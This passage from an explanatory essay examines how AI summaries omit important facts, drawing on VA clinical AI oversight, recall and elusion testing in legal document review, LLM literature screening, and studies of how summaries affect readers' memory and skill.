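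One VA leader said the policy was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", in keeping with federal instructions to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. This makes some sense, since the clinician who knows the patient is often best placed to spot a false statement. But a single clinician can't see that a popular prompt regularly leaves out allergies, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many summaries.

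*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that, after the January memorandum, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that "clinicians only use AI as a support ..." and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. This doesn't answer the concern about omissions, because a physician who reads an incomplete summary still makes her decision without the missing fact.

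VA OIG made three recommendations, and the department set April 2027 as its target for all of them:

| Recommendation | Department's reply |
|---|---|
| Review current use, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them | Agreed in principle; a working group will write guidance, including penalties for inappropriate use |
| Consider whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to chat tools | Agreed; guidance will cover testing before use and continued monitoring |
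| Add AI risks to existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed; the patient safety centre is working on training materials and changes to the reporting systems |

Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspectors also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. Colleagues had reviewed the inspectors' prompts, and the inspectors confirmed afterwards that the output was faithful to the source material. This was more care than the department required of its clinicians. But confirming that each statement matches its source doesn't reveal what the AI left out, unless someone also goes back through the transcripts.

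### Why omissions rarely appear in incident reports

The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. With so many staff interested in the tools, errors more likely went unrecorded than never occurred. The system had no category for AI, and the VA had no way to identify which records clinicians had written with AI. The patient safety centre's AI lead explained that staff may file a report according to what happened to the patient, without identifying the AI's role.

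The incidents that reached the news in the summer of 2026 were mostly false statements by ambient scribes, not omissions from chart summaries. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, warned that scribes were getting drugs and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use and that regulators oversaw none of them as a medical device. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported that a scribe had recorded "no demyelination" (no loss of the coating around nerves) as serious nerve damage, which alarmed the patient (*英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯，誤記藥物與診斷恐危及病人安全*, 2026). *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter.

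Patients can recognise false statements like these when they read their own letters, but they may never see the chart summary that a doctor reads before meeting them. It is hard to find documented cases in which a detail missing from an AI summary changed a patient's care. The Stanford draft that left out a completed course of antibiotics comes close, but a doctor noticed the omission.

Suppose the breathless woman's face once swelled after she took lisinopril, but the summary omits this and the physician prescribes the drug again. Her face swells, and a nurse reports an adverse drug reaction. An investigator finds the old warning in one of the 359 notes and may conclude that the physician failed to read the record. To blame the summary as well, the investigator would have to know that the physician relied on one and see what it said. If the software writes a new summary each time someone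 opens the chart, the one the physician read may no longer exist, whereas a false statement that a doctor has copied into the record stays there as evidence.

Even modest losses at each step would leave very few reports. Suppose 1,000 omissions each lead to a wrong decision. If staff notice one in five of these decisions, trace half of those to a missing fact, connect half of those to an AI summary and report one in five of those, they file ten reports. These proportions are invented, but they show why a small number of reports, or none, is weak evidence of how often omissions cause harm.

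Reporting AI errors is becoming easier. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to them (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The VA's patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to its own system, although its first request for one, in 2025, did not get a decision. A new category will mainly help with errors that staff already recognise as AI errors.

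The centre's other plan may uncover more omissions. When staff do a root cause analysis to find out why a patient came to harm, the centre wants them to consider whether AI contributed to the harm. Because the investigation starts with the harm, nobody needs to have already noticed the gap in the summary. But it will still miss omissions that cause no obvious harm, and investigators will need a copy of what the clinician read.

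## Document review in law, research and government

The VA's reporting system relied on staff to notice what an AI summary had left out. Lawyers have a routine way to look for what their software missed. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company may hold millions of emails and files, so its lawyers use software to help decide which ones to hand over.

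This software keeps or discards whole documents instead of summarising them, so its omissions are much easier to count than a summary's.

### Recall and the elusion test

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the filter keeps, and precision is the share of the kept documents that are relevant. Lawyers can measure precision by reading what the filter kept. To measure recall, they also need to know how many relevant documents are in the discarded pile, which nobody has read. In an elusion test, they estimate this number by reading a random sample of the pile.

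In a hypothetical lawsuit, the software finds 3,240 relevant documents and discards 90,000 others. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find that six, or 0.4%, are relevant. At that rate, the software missed about 360 relevant documents. It therefore found 3,240 of about 3,600, a recall of 90%.

The 0.4% is the elusion rate, and it makes the review look better than it was. The lawyers could truthfully report that 99.6% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, even though they had missed a tenth of the relevant ones. The estimate is also rough because it depends on only six documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 130 to 780, so the true recall could be anywhere from 81% to 96%.

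Relevant documents may remain in the pile even if a random sample contains none. As a rule of thumb, lawyers can then be 95% confident that the share of relevant documents in the whole pile is below 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of documents sampled. If they had read 300 documents and found none relevant, up to 1% of the pile, or 900 documents, could still be relevant, and recall could be as low as 78%.

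In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers not to treat elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) as the opposite of recall (the share of relevant documents that the software keeps). In their example, 100,000 documents in a collection of a million are relevant. The software keeps 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. An elusion rate of 5% sounds low, but here it means that the software missed 45,000 relevant documents and its recall was 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for this kind of review, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

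### How much lawyers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, compared the share of relevant documents that lawyers' searches found with the share the lawyers believed they had found. Two lawyers were defending a company in a large lawsuit, and an IBM search system held almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) for the case. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

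On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, but recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron used to measure it. To find the missing documents, they took random samples from parts of the database where they expected some to be. They did not let the lawyers know which documents in the test came from their own searches. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so the true recall may have been even lower.

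The searches failed mainly because people use different words for the same thing. The paralegals searched for "accident", the word used by people who were critical of what had happened. But people who might have been to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", so the search was especially likely to miss documents by the people whose accounts mattered most. For another request, Blair and Maron found five different names for one technical system in the database, and stopped looking after 40 hours because they ran out of time.

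Narrowing a search made the problem worse. A one-word search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of the word and the document contains it. If each has a probability of 0.7, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A search that requires five words has ten such conditions, so the chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The paralegals often combined four or five terms because a single term could return thousands of documents.

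Language models recognise synonyms, so a modern tool would probably avoid many of these failures. But the lawyers were also overconfident for another reason, which applies to summaries too. They saw only the documents that the searches had found, and 79% of those were relevant. They knew the case well and could recognise an important document, but they could not remember everything in 350,000 pages. A physician who reads an accurate one-page summary is in a similar position.

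Blair and Maron also tested whether the lawyers were confusing precision with recall. If they were, the results that satisfied them immediately should have been unusually precise. Those results had a precision of 85%, compared with 79% overall, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was small, so it neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

### Language models in legal review

Lawyers now use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from their decisions on some documents and predicts which of the others are relevant. The usual alternative is to have people read everything, but they miss relevant documents too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of them.

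With a language model, lawyers describe in ordinary words what makes a document relevant, and the model classifies each one without this training on examples. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested Relativity's tool, aiR, on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, aiR had a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. Its results were more mixed when it had to sort documents by legal issue.

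A larger test at the law firm Redgrave in 2026 used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence about whether a company had followed federal rules on marketing and controlled substances, so reviewers had to apply a legal standard. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's own blog, that aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using older machine-learning software found 64%. The lawyer who ran aiR worked for about 18 hours, and the team worked for 1,123.

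The elusion rates were 1% and 3%. Someone who saw only these numbers might not guess that the second review had missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and dispute the comparison. With aiR, the software made the final decision. With the older method, a document had to pass both the software and a junior contract lawyer. Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both tools under both rules:

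| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Software, then contract lawyers | 60% | 64% |

The published result compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. When the same people or software make the final decision, aiR has no advantage in recall. However, the older software reached 97% recall by passing on 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. aiR passed on only about 22%, calculated from its published recall and precision. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that handing over everything the older software selected would probably cost too much. They prefer a method they developed, which did about as well as aiR after learning from 2,000 human decisions.

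The table also shows that the older review missed relevant documents mainly because the contract lawyers didn't recognise them. The software gave the lawyers 97% of the relevant documents, and they recognised about two-thirds of those. In the notation of the invented calculation, *c* was 0.97 and *r* was about 0.66.

### Checking the wrong pile

The Redgrave team had checked its older review in the usual way, by sampling the documents that had been set aside. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that this check put recall at 100%, while the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. When a contract lawyer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the team did not hand it over, and the software learned from the wrong decision. The usual check could not detect these errors. Cameron concludes that a check has to cover people and software together. A hospital could miss errors in the same way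 if it audited only the text of its summaries.

After the test, the expert looked again at 151 documents that aiR had marked relevant and he had not, with the tool's reasons and quotations in front of him. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling sees this as evidence that AI can help an expert catch what he missed. Cameron replies that the expert may simply have found the reasons persuasive, since no second expert checked whether the changes were right. The expert also saw no arguments against the documents he had already marked relevant, so the exercise could only add to them.

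Disagreement about relevance affects every recall figure. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two reviewers by dividing the number of documents both call relevant by the number at least one does. The result was 0.32 for the expert and the contract lawyers. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found values between 0.16 and 0.35, and one archivist's two reviews of the same documents agreed at 0.60 to 0.81. The contract lawyers' recall of 64% therefore partly measures how far they agreed with the expert about what was relevant.

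### What happens in court

Lawyers also have a safeguard that hospitals lack, an opponent who wants the missing documents. In a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, a group of health insurers applied a learning model to nearly three million documents and then reviewed more than 103,000 by hand (Boehning and Toal, 2026, *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies*). In August 2022, the insurers told the court they were substantially finished, having handed over fewer than 18,000 documents.

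Walgreens knew that some of the same insurers had produced about 140,000 documents in a similar case against CVS, another pharmacy chain. Walgreens found relevant documents from the CVS case that the insurers had not handed over in this one. eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the software had scored these documents below the insurers' cutoff of 64 points. The insurers then produced over 280,000 more documents, and a review under court supervision later identified another 77,000. The judge ordered the insurers to pay Walgreens' legal costs for its motion.

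The software was only partly to blame. The insurers had also narrowed their definition of relevance partway through, made arithmetic errors and excluded more than 500,000 unread documents from the process. Walgreens could show that documents were missing because it had seen them elsewhere, but usually no one has a separate record of what a patient's chart summary should contain, though sometimes the patient does.

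Courts don't always make lawyers share the results of their checks. In June 2026, a federal court in California ruled on LinkedIn's use of aiR in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) explains that the court treated the language model like earlier review software and did not require LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates or error rate. LinkedIn only had to tell its opponent that aiR made the final decisions and that people checked samples of each type of result.

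### Screening studies for systematic reviews

Researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They search databases, often get thousands of results and read the abstracts to decide which studies to examine in full. AI could do much of this reading, but the researchers may never see a study it wrongly rejects. Wrongly accepting a study only adds to their reading time.

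*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) re-examined 54 attempts by language models to screen the literature for three reviews. The attempts missed between 14% and 100% of the relevant papers, and 46 of them missed more than half. One of the worst models was very small, with three billion parameters, so these results don't represent what the strongest models could do at the time. They do show that a research team can miss most of its evidence by picking a poor model or giving it poor instructions.

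Cao and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. In screening, their system found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. It correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant studies, compared with 98.1% for the humans. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 abstracts of which 100 were relevant, the system would pass on about 305 abstracts and miss about three relevant studies, while the human reviewers would pass on about 270 and miss about 18.

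The researchers then used the system to repeat 12 published reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its thorough methods. It found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed, and wrongly excluded a median of zero. With the updated evidence, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. The researchers built the system themselves, but the finding matters for any comparison between AI and careful people, because even the published list of studies was incomplete.

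AI is less reliable at checking details, at least in one experiment. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers asked a model to check information that people had taken from the studies in a review. It suggested some relevant passages that the people had left out, but it also proposed many duplicates and caught few of the errors that the researchers had planted. Its answers sounded confident and cited page numbers, so a reader might have trusted them more than they deserved.

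### Summaries of research

Even when screening doesn't miss a study, a summary can omit the limits of its findings. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader than the evidence. For example, "the drug reduced pain in this group of patients" might become "the drug reduces pain", which omits who took part.

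Some models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The models are now out of date, but newer ones in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so later models may not be more accurate.

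An audit could easily miss this kind of loss, because the summary still includes the drug, the disease and the result, and leaves out only the restriction. A physician whose patient is 85 might then prescribe a drug that researchers had tested only on people under 65.

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, compared AI summaries with those of leading experts. Ten specialists each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on a different clinical question. An AI system that searched PubMed, a database of medical research, answered the same ten questions with three different models. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions they had not answered, without knowing who had written each summary.

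| Author | Completeness (out of 10) | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache specialist | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

The differences between the specialists and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, could be due to chance. Still, the judges preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, about twice as often as if they had picked at random from the four summaries. They also correctly identified which summary was the specialist's in 32 of 50.

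In their comments, the judges said the AI summaries left out landmark trials, drug doses and warnings about treatments that were no longer recommended. They valued authors who interpreted the evidence instead of listing it, for example by pointing out that it was too early to draw a conclusion. But the AI summaries sometimes included more useful details. One judge correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave ranges of doses.

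Some of the gaps arose because the system read only abstracts, so it could not include a dose or side effect that appeared only in the full article. The summaries date from early 2025, and a current system that reads whole articles might avoid these gaps. The chart summary tool in San Diego had the same kind of gap because it did not receive nurses' notes.

The ten judges had no complete list of what each summary should contain. They deducted a point for each flaw they noticed, so the completeness scores depend on what they happened to remember. The judges had an average of almost 22 years of medical experience. A junior doctor reading the same summary would be much less likely to notice that an important trial was missing.

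### Meetings and public submissions

Two early trials in ordinary office work led to opposite conclusions about whether summaries are worth using. In *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts to Productivity* (2023), Cambon, Hecht and colleagues at Microsoft asked people to catch up on a meeting they had missed and write a summary of it. People with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, took about 11 minutes, compared with about 43 for those without it. Their summaries contained an average of 11.1 of 15 key points, while those written without Copilot contained 12.4.

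The Copilot users therefore saved three-quarters of the time and lost about a tenth of the points. For most meetings, that would be a good trade-off. But the averages don't show which points were lost, and Microsoft was testing its own product.

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether AI could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff and Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, each summarised five submissions. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81% of the available points and the AI's 47%.

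Llama 2 did badly at finding references to ASIC and explaining their context, which was much of what the regulator wanted. The assessors thought such summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them against the originals. The model was weak even for early 2024, and ASIC had little time to improve its prompts, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Facts that the AI finds but does not use

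A user who worries about omissions might test an AI by asking it about a few important facts. If the AI answers correctly, the user may assume it also used those facts in reaching its conclusions. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested this assumption with companies' financial reports.

In one study, researchers wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement, for each of 12 American companies and inserted it into a report. They asked a language model how likely it was to recommend selling the company's shares, then replaced the paragraph with neutral text of the same length and asked again. The difference between the two answers measures how much the risk influenced the model's judgment. They repeated the test with increasing amounts of unrelated text around the paragraph, for a total length of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

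In the shortest version, the risk raised the model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became too small to distinguish from that of neutral text. Yet at 128,000 tokens the model could still answer direct questions about the risk for all 12 companies. Liu and Liu found the same pattern with 20 real annual reports from which they removed a genuine disclosure. With stronger models the effect persisted in longer versions, and with the largest open model it was still 3.4 points at full length.

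They also tried to fix the problem by changing how the model worked:

| Method | Influence of the risk on the decision |
|---|---|
| Letting the model reason for longer | Not restored |
| Repeating the paragraph word for word near the decision | Little change |
| Summarising the report in parts and deciding from the notes | None, even in the shortest report |
| Restating the key facts in a structured form just before the decision | 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens |

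The third method is closest to the tool at NYU that summarised its own summaries. The notes left out the risk, so the model had no information about it when making its decision. The last method worked for all 12 companies, but its effect was more than twice as large as in the shortest report. Liu and Liu did not establish how much weight the risk should have, so the restatement may have made the model give it too much.

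The experiment involved no human readers, and Liu and Liu call their paper a very preliminary draft. If the result holds for medical records, an AI could correctly tell a physician who asked that the breathless woman had once reacted badly to lisinopril, yet still suggest a treatment that ignored the reaction. To test for this, a hospital would have to remove the reaction from a copy of the record and see whether the suggestion changed.

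### Why a summary is harder to sample

Lawyers and systematic reviewers routinely estimate how much relevant material they have discarded, and Blair and Maron compared such an estimate with what users believed. Clinical researchers rarely make the estimate or the comparison. Researchers at San Diego and Stanford counted the omissions that doctors happened to notice, but did not ask the doctors what share of the important facts they thought a summary contained.

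The legal methods don't transfer easily to evaluating summaries. Cameron, in *Comment*, argues that recall and precision measure whether software found the right documents, not whether its summaries are faithful to them. A lawyer can mark a document as relevant or irrelevant, but a chronology of events has no single correct version to check it against. Two good chronologies of the same case may include different facts, and one that includes all the right facts may still be bad because it puts them in the wrong order.

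A summary also leaves out most of every note, including the notes it draws on, so there is no separate discarded pile. The transplant assessment missing in San Diego was in a note the model had received, so a reviewer who sampled only the unused notes would not have found it. A summary may also preserve a fact only partly, as when it changes "severe" to "moderate" or describes a drug reaction as a medication adjustment.

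Hospitals could still try a version of the elusion test. A physician would read a summary, then a random sample of the patient's notes, and mark any note with an important fact that the summary lacked. This would reveal little about a single patient's summary. If the physician read 60 of the breathless woman's 359 notes and marked none, then by the rule of thumb, up to 5% of her notes, or about 18, could still contain important facts missing from the summary.

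The test would work better across many patients, but it would need to be large. If physicians read 3,000 notes from many records of this size and found no important omission, the true rate could still be as high as one note in 1,000. At 359 notes per patient, roughly one patient in three could then have an important omission. Reading 3,000 notes of the same average length as the woman's would take about 34 hours, plus the time needed to understand each patient's situation. That is little work for a hospital that produces thousands of summaries a week.

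Sampling individual notes would still miss facts that matter only in combination, such as the three increases in the woman's dose of water tablets. A physician reviewing any one of those notes would see a routine dose change and mark it unimportant.

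## What readers of summaries remember and learn

Suppose the emergency physician has read the summary and examined the breathless woman, and an hour later a blood test shows that she is badly anaemic. One of her 359 notes, by a nurse, mentions that she had black stools in the spring, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The AI left this out because it seemed unrelated to her heart and lungs. A physician who had seen the note while skimming might now remember it and realise that blood loss is making her breathless, but one who had read only the summary would never have seen it.

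The physician can still search the record for signs of bleeding, and severe anaemia is a good reason to do so. The gap matters more when the later clue is vague, such as the patient seeming more tired than she should be, because the physician may not think to search.

An AI summary could affect how much the physician remembers about this patient, how well they understand her illness, and how good they are at reading records years later. A reader can lose one of these and keep the others, though people often treat them as one thing.

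### Memory

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl et al., 2021) reports three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied patterns and could memorise them or keep looking back at the original. When the researchers made looking back harder, people did it less. They did worse at copying but remembered the patterns better in an unexpected test. In the second experiment, looking back more harmed memory even when participants knew about the test. In the third, people who had to look back as much as possible but knew about the test avoided almost all of this harm.

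A physician who reads a summary intending to remember it may remember most of what it contains, but that intention doesn't help with details the summary omitted, such as the black stools. According to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, people who unexpectedly lose access to their notes perform worse than those who relied on memory alone.

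Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011 that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later. This finding, known as the "Google effect", is weaker than its fame suggests. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in a large project that repeated published social science experiments. These failures don't undermine Grinschgl's experiments, which measured how much people offloaded, not what they expected to find later.

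The other finding comes from a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. In the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues call the study suggestive at most, because a published critique has documented problems with its analysis and reporting. Quoting also tests only memory for exact wording, and someone who let ChatGPT choose the words may still remember the argument.

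Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, expected using a chatbot to harm memory. They asked 60 people to write short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles. Half used Google and half used a chatbot, whose answers they could check on the web. The chatbot users reported a lower workload, but both groups did about equally well on a surprise test half an hour later. With only 30 people in each group, the researchers could have missed moderate harm to memory.

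They also describe an experiment by Ju in which participants read an article, wrote a summary of it and answered five questions from memory. Those who had AI help with the summary gave 25.1% fewer correct answers than those who wrote it alone. Both groups were supposed to read the article, so the AI-assisted group probably did worse because they did less of the writing. Their situation is closer to that of a doctor who accepts an AI draft of a hospital course summary than to that of one who reads a chart summary instead of the notes.

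### Memory under time pressure

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, ran the experiment most like reading a chart. They asked 393 online participants to imagine that they were on a city council. A company had offered to deal with the water pollution it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents about the pollution, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. They had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay explaining why.

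The researchers gave participants 10 or 30 minutes and varied when they could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all seven documents. Afterwards, they wrote down the main idea of each document they could remember, for up to seven points. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

| Chatbot available | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min |
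|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 1.96 | 2.23 | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 1.85 | 2.03 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.94 | 2.56 | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.11 | 2.99 | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than people who never had it. With 10 minutes, all groups remembered about two documents, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The chatbot made little difference to how much hurried readers remembered because they didn't remember much without it either.

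Under time pressure, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant.

The emergency physician, who has only a few minutes for the record, is more like the participants who had 10 minutes. A good summary may improve her decision without much reducing what she remembers. A specialist who sets aside half an hour for a complicated patient has more to lose by relying on a summary.

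Participants also judged whether eight statements about the documents were true. Average scores were between 50% and 59% in all groups, and the chatbot made no clear difference. Zhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not affect comprehension. But people who guessed every answer would have scored about 50%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

When given 30 minutes, people with constant access to the chatbot were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34% correct, compared with 44% for those without it). Physicians also need to judge how far to trust what they read, because a diagnosis confirmed by a specialist deserves more weight than one recorded with a question mark. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between the groups, so they probably had not noticed the difference.

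### Understanding

Even a complete summary may leave people with a shallower understanding. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. In the second, 1,979 people received the same results either as linked websites or as a summary.

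Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and less original. The differences appeared even when the core facts were the same, so omissions can't fully explain them. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the sources themselves.

However, as Zhi and colleagues point out, Melumad and Yun relied on people's own ratings of how much they had learned. Thin advice may also reflect a lack of effort rather than of knowledge, especially since participants' pay did not depend on its quality.

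Studies of programmers test understanding more directly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two short tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the full solution. All then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the developers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

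How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
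| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. People who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 40 experienced freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers scored each developer by the estimated share of steps saved by using AI. If a job would take 20 steps without AI and took 11 with it, the score is 9/20, or 0.45. Developers with higher scores generally understood their own programs less well, except for a group who had used AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

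### Connecting a later clue

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, come closest to testing whether people notice something later because they remember what came before. Their 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. For a third, they read only a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without advance warning, asked participants to find them.

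| Program | Errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with the chatbot. A doctor may likewise notice an odd test result because it doesn't fit what the doctor remembers about the patient.

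The chatbot still saved participants time overall. They spent about ten minutes less on programming and 30 seconds more looking for errors. But they found fewer errors, and each program was a single short piece of code. Some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. A person who reads only a chart summary may be worse off than the chatbot users, who had at least worked with the code and tested it.

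Not every study has found a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between those who programmed with AI and those who didn't. In another experiment, with 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance on the task but not comprehension of the existing code. Both experiments are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Lasting skill

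Shen and Tamkin write about skill formation, but their participants took the quiz on the same day. To find out whether AI erodes skill, researchers have to test people without AI after they have used it for weeks or years. The comparison with calculators is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills.

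AI can also help students learn. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 in which students who used language models generally did better, though with important caveats. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, personalised learning aids based on language models raised students' knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation across 12 trials. The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly show a large loss or a very large gain, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

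These comparisons may not apply to summaries. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to enter, while an AI summary tool selects the information for the reader. Hospitals also buy these tools so that doctors can read less, rather than to teach them as a learning aid should. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will affect skill differently from earlier tools.

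Doctors seem to get better at reading records with practice. The Oregon trainees, for instance, found many more of the planted problems on their second attempt. A junior doctor who has always had summaries may get less of this practice, and none of the experiments above tested the effect of that.

The most direct evidence on lasting skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy rather than summaries. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in hospitals that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Losing the habit of looking carefully would explain the drop. But according to Margondai and colleagues, critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.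 Also, the average number of growths found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Margondai and colleagues cite earlier research on pilots, in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If summaries had the same effect, doctors would still know how to find a note but might become worse at judging what it means for the patient.

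Developers report different effects of AI on their learning. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before. Some said they had learned new skills. Both accounts could be right, since a developer might learn about more things with AI but in less depth.

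### Who took part in the studies

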